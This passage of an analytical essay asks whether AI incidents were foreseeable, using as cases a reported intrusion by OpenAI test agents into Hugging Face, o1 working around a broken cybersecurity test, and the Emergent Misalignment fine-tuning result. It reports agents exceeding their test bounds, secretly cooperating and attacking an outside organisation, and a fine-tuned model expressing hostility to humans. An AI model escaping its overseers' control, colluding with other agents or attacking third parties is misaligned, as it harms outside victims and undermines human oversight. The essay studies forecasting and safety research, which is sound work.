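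OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on its o1 model describes an even closer precedent. Part of a cybersecurity test had failed to start, and the model worked around the fault and got the answer in a way the testers had not intended. It stayed within OpenAI's test equipment and did no harm, but it had gone beyond the exercise to get a result.

Researchers also had general names for the agents' behaviour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes "specification gaming", in which a system finds an unexpected way to satisfy its instructions while defeating their purpose. It lists cyberattacks as a separate danger and mentions that several AI systems may cause harm by interacting in unexpected ways. Earlier in 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, had examined this last kind of harm, including secret cooperation between AI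 agents.

None of these records describes hundreds of agents in a test joining forces to attack another AI company, although each part of the event had been named separately. The Deepwater Horizon blowout was the same type of surprise.

The usefulness of the earlier records depended on who read them. Hugging Face already had the usual reasons to guard against intruders, and many of the same defences apply to both people and programs. OpenAI's own report on o1 contained a more specific warning, and the company did try to isolate the agents. A warning about cooperation between agents would have given testers a reason to look for messages between agents as well as attempts to get out.

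The two forecasting exercises closest in time were about much bigger events. LEAP's panel had often named cyberattacks as a route to a major harm event, but the intrusion would not count as one because nobody has reported 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from it. Cotra gave a 0.5% probability to an irreversible loss of control, but OpenAI contained its agents. Neither exercise covered the likelihood of AI agents briefly escaping control and harming an outside organisation. Compilers could cover that gap by asking about several levels of harm, from a single intrusion to a disaster.

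### A research result that outsiders rated in advance

Hindsight usually makes it hard to know how surprising a research result was. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user, and then asked the model about other subjects. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, it gave dangerous advice or made claims such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not do this.

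Before releasing the paper, the researchers showed outside researchers a long list that mixed the real experimental results with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Evans, the outsiders found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's hostility to humans and its mentions of Hitler. Even Yudkowsky said after publication that he would not have predicted the result.

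These ratings are better evidence than asking people afterwards, but they are not probabilities. "Highly surprising" could mean a 20% chance to one person and 0.1% to another. It would also help to know how the outsiders rated the invented results. If they found every result involving Hitler highly surprising, the ratings would be weak evidence about this particular experiment.

The survey also cannot show whether anyone had thought of the result before, because the list itself suggested it to the outsiders. Their answers could show at most that they thought it unlikely. To find out whether it was an unknown unknown for them, the researchers would have had to ask an open question first, such as "What else will change if we train a model to write unsafe code?", and only then show the list.

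Earlier work had described similar effects. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that further training can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the training material is harmless. A model with weakened safeguards complies with harmful requests, whereas Betley and colleagues' model was hostile when nobody had asked for anything harmful. Also in 2023, a widely read post on the forum LessWrong about the "Waluigi effect" argued that training a model to play a good character may make it easier to bring out the opposite one. The post was speculative and did not involve training on unsafe code. Betley and colleagues' result is best classed as named in kind but not in the form it took. A security team that had read these texts would still have had little reason to check a coding model for hostility to humans.

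### When a search finds no earlier record

None of the events above clearly belongs in the group with no earlier record, partly because people choose to study events that match an existing forecast or belong to a subject with a large literature. An event that nobody had described would be less likely to appear in such a comparison, since there would be no forecast to compare it with.

Even when a search does find nothing, the conclusion depends on how good the search was. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody described something very like the Hugging Face intrusion before July 2026. If such a description exists, she has a 70% chance of finding it. The chance that one exists after she has found nothing is

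(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.31.

The chance that somebody had described it is still almost one in three. That chance falls to 7% if she would have found an existing description 95% of the time, but few searches of forum posts, company documents and private reports are that thorough.

Some early descriptions can't be found because the people who wrote them kept them secret. Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. It wasn't published until 1949, so someone who searched the open literature after the bombing of Hiroshima would have missed one of the most important early records. AI companies also have reasons to keep quiet about how their systems might fail.

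Other records are public but use different words. The phrase "emergent misalignment" was new in 2025, so a search for it finds nothing earlier, while a search for "fine-tuning" and "safety" finds the work by Qi and colleagues. Some are hard to find in longer texts, such as the explanations LEAP's panellists write for their forecasts. The published reports quote only a small part of these explanations.

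A determined searcher can also find too many forecasts, because after the intrusion any earlier sentence about AI and hacking may look prophetic. One remedy is to write down what counts as a forecast before searching. For the Hugging Face case, a researcher might require that a text mention agents under test, an outside victim and the absence of any instruction to attack that victim. Neither *AI 2027* nor OpenAI's report on o1 would meet these criteria. A second person who doesn't know which texts came before the event could apply the same criteria to a mixture of earlier and later texts.

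Surprise is easier to measure before the news is out. OpenAI could have followed the example of Betley and colleagues in the weeks between discovering the cause of the intrusion and publishing its report, if secrecy and its duties to Hugging Face allowed. It could have asked security researchers to describe the most likely serious accident in an AI test that year, and then to give probabilities for ten accidents, nine invented and one real. The descriptions would show whether the researchers had thought of the event, and the probabilities would show how likely they considered it once it was named.
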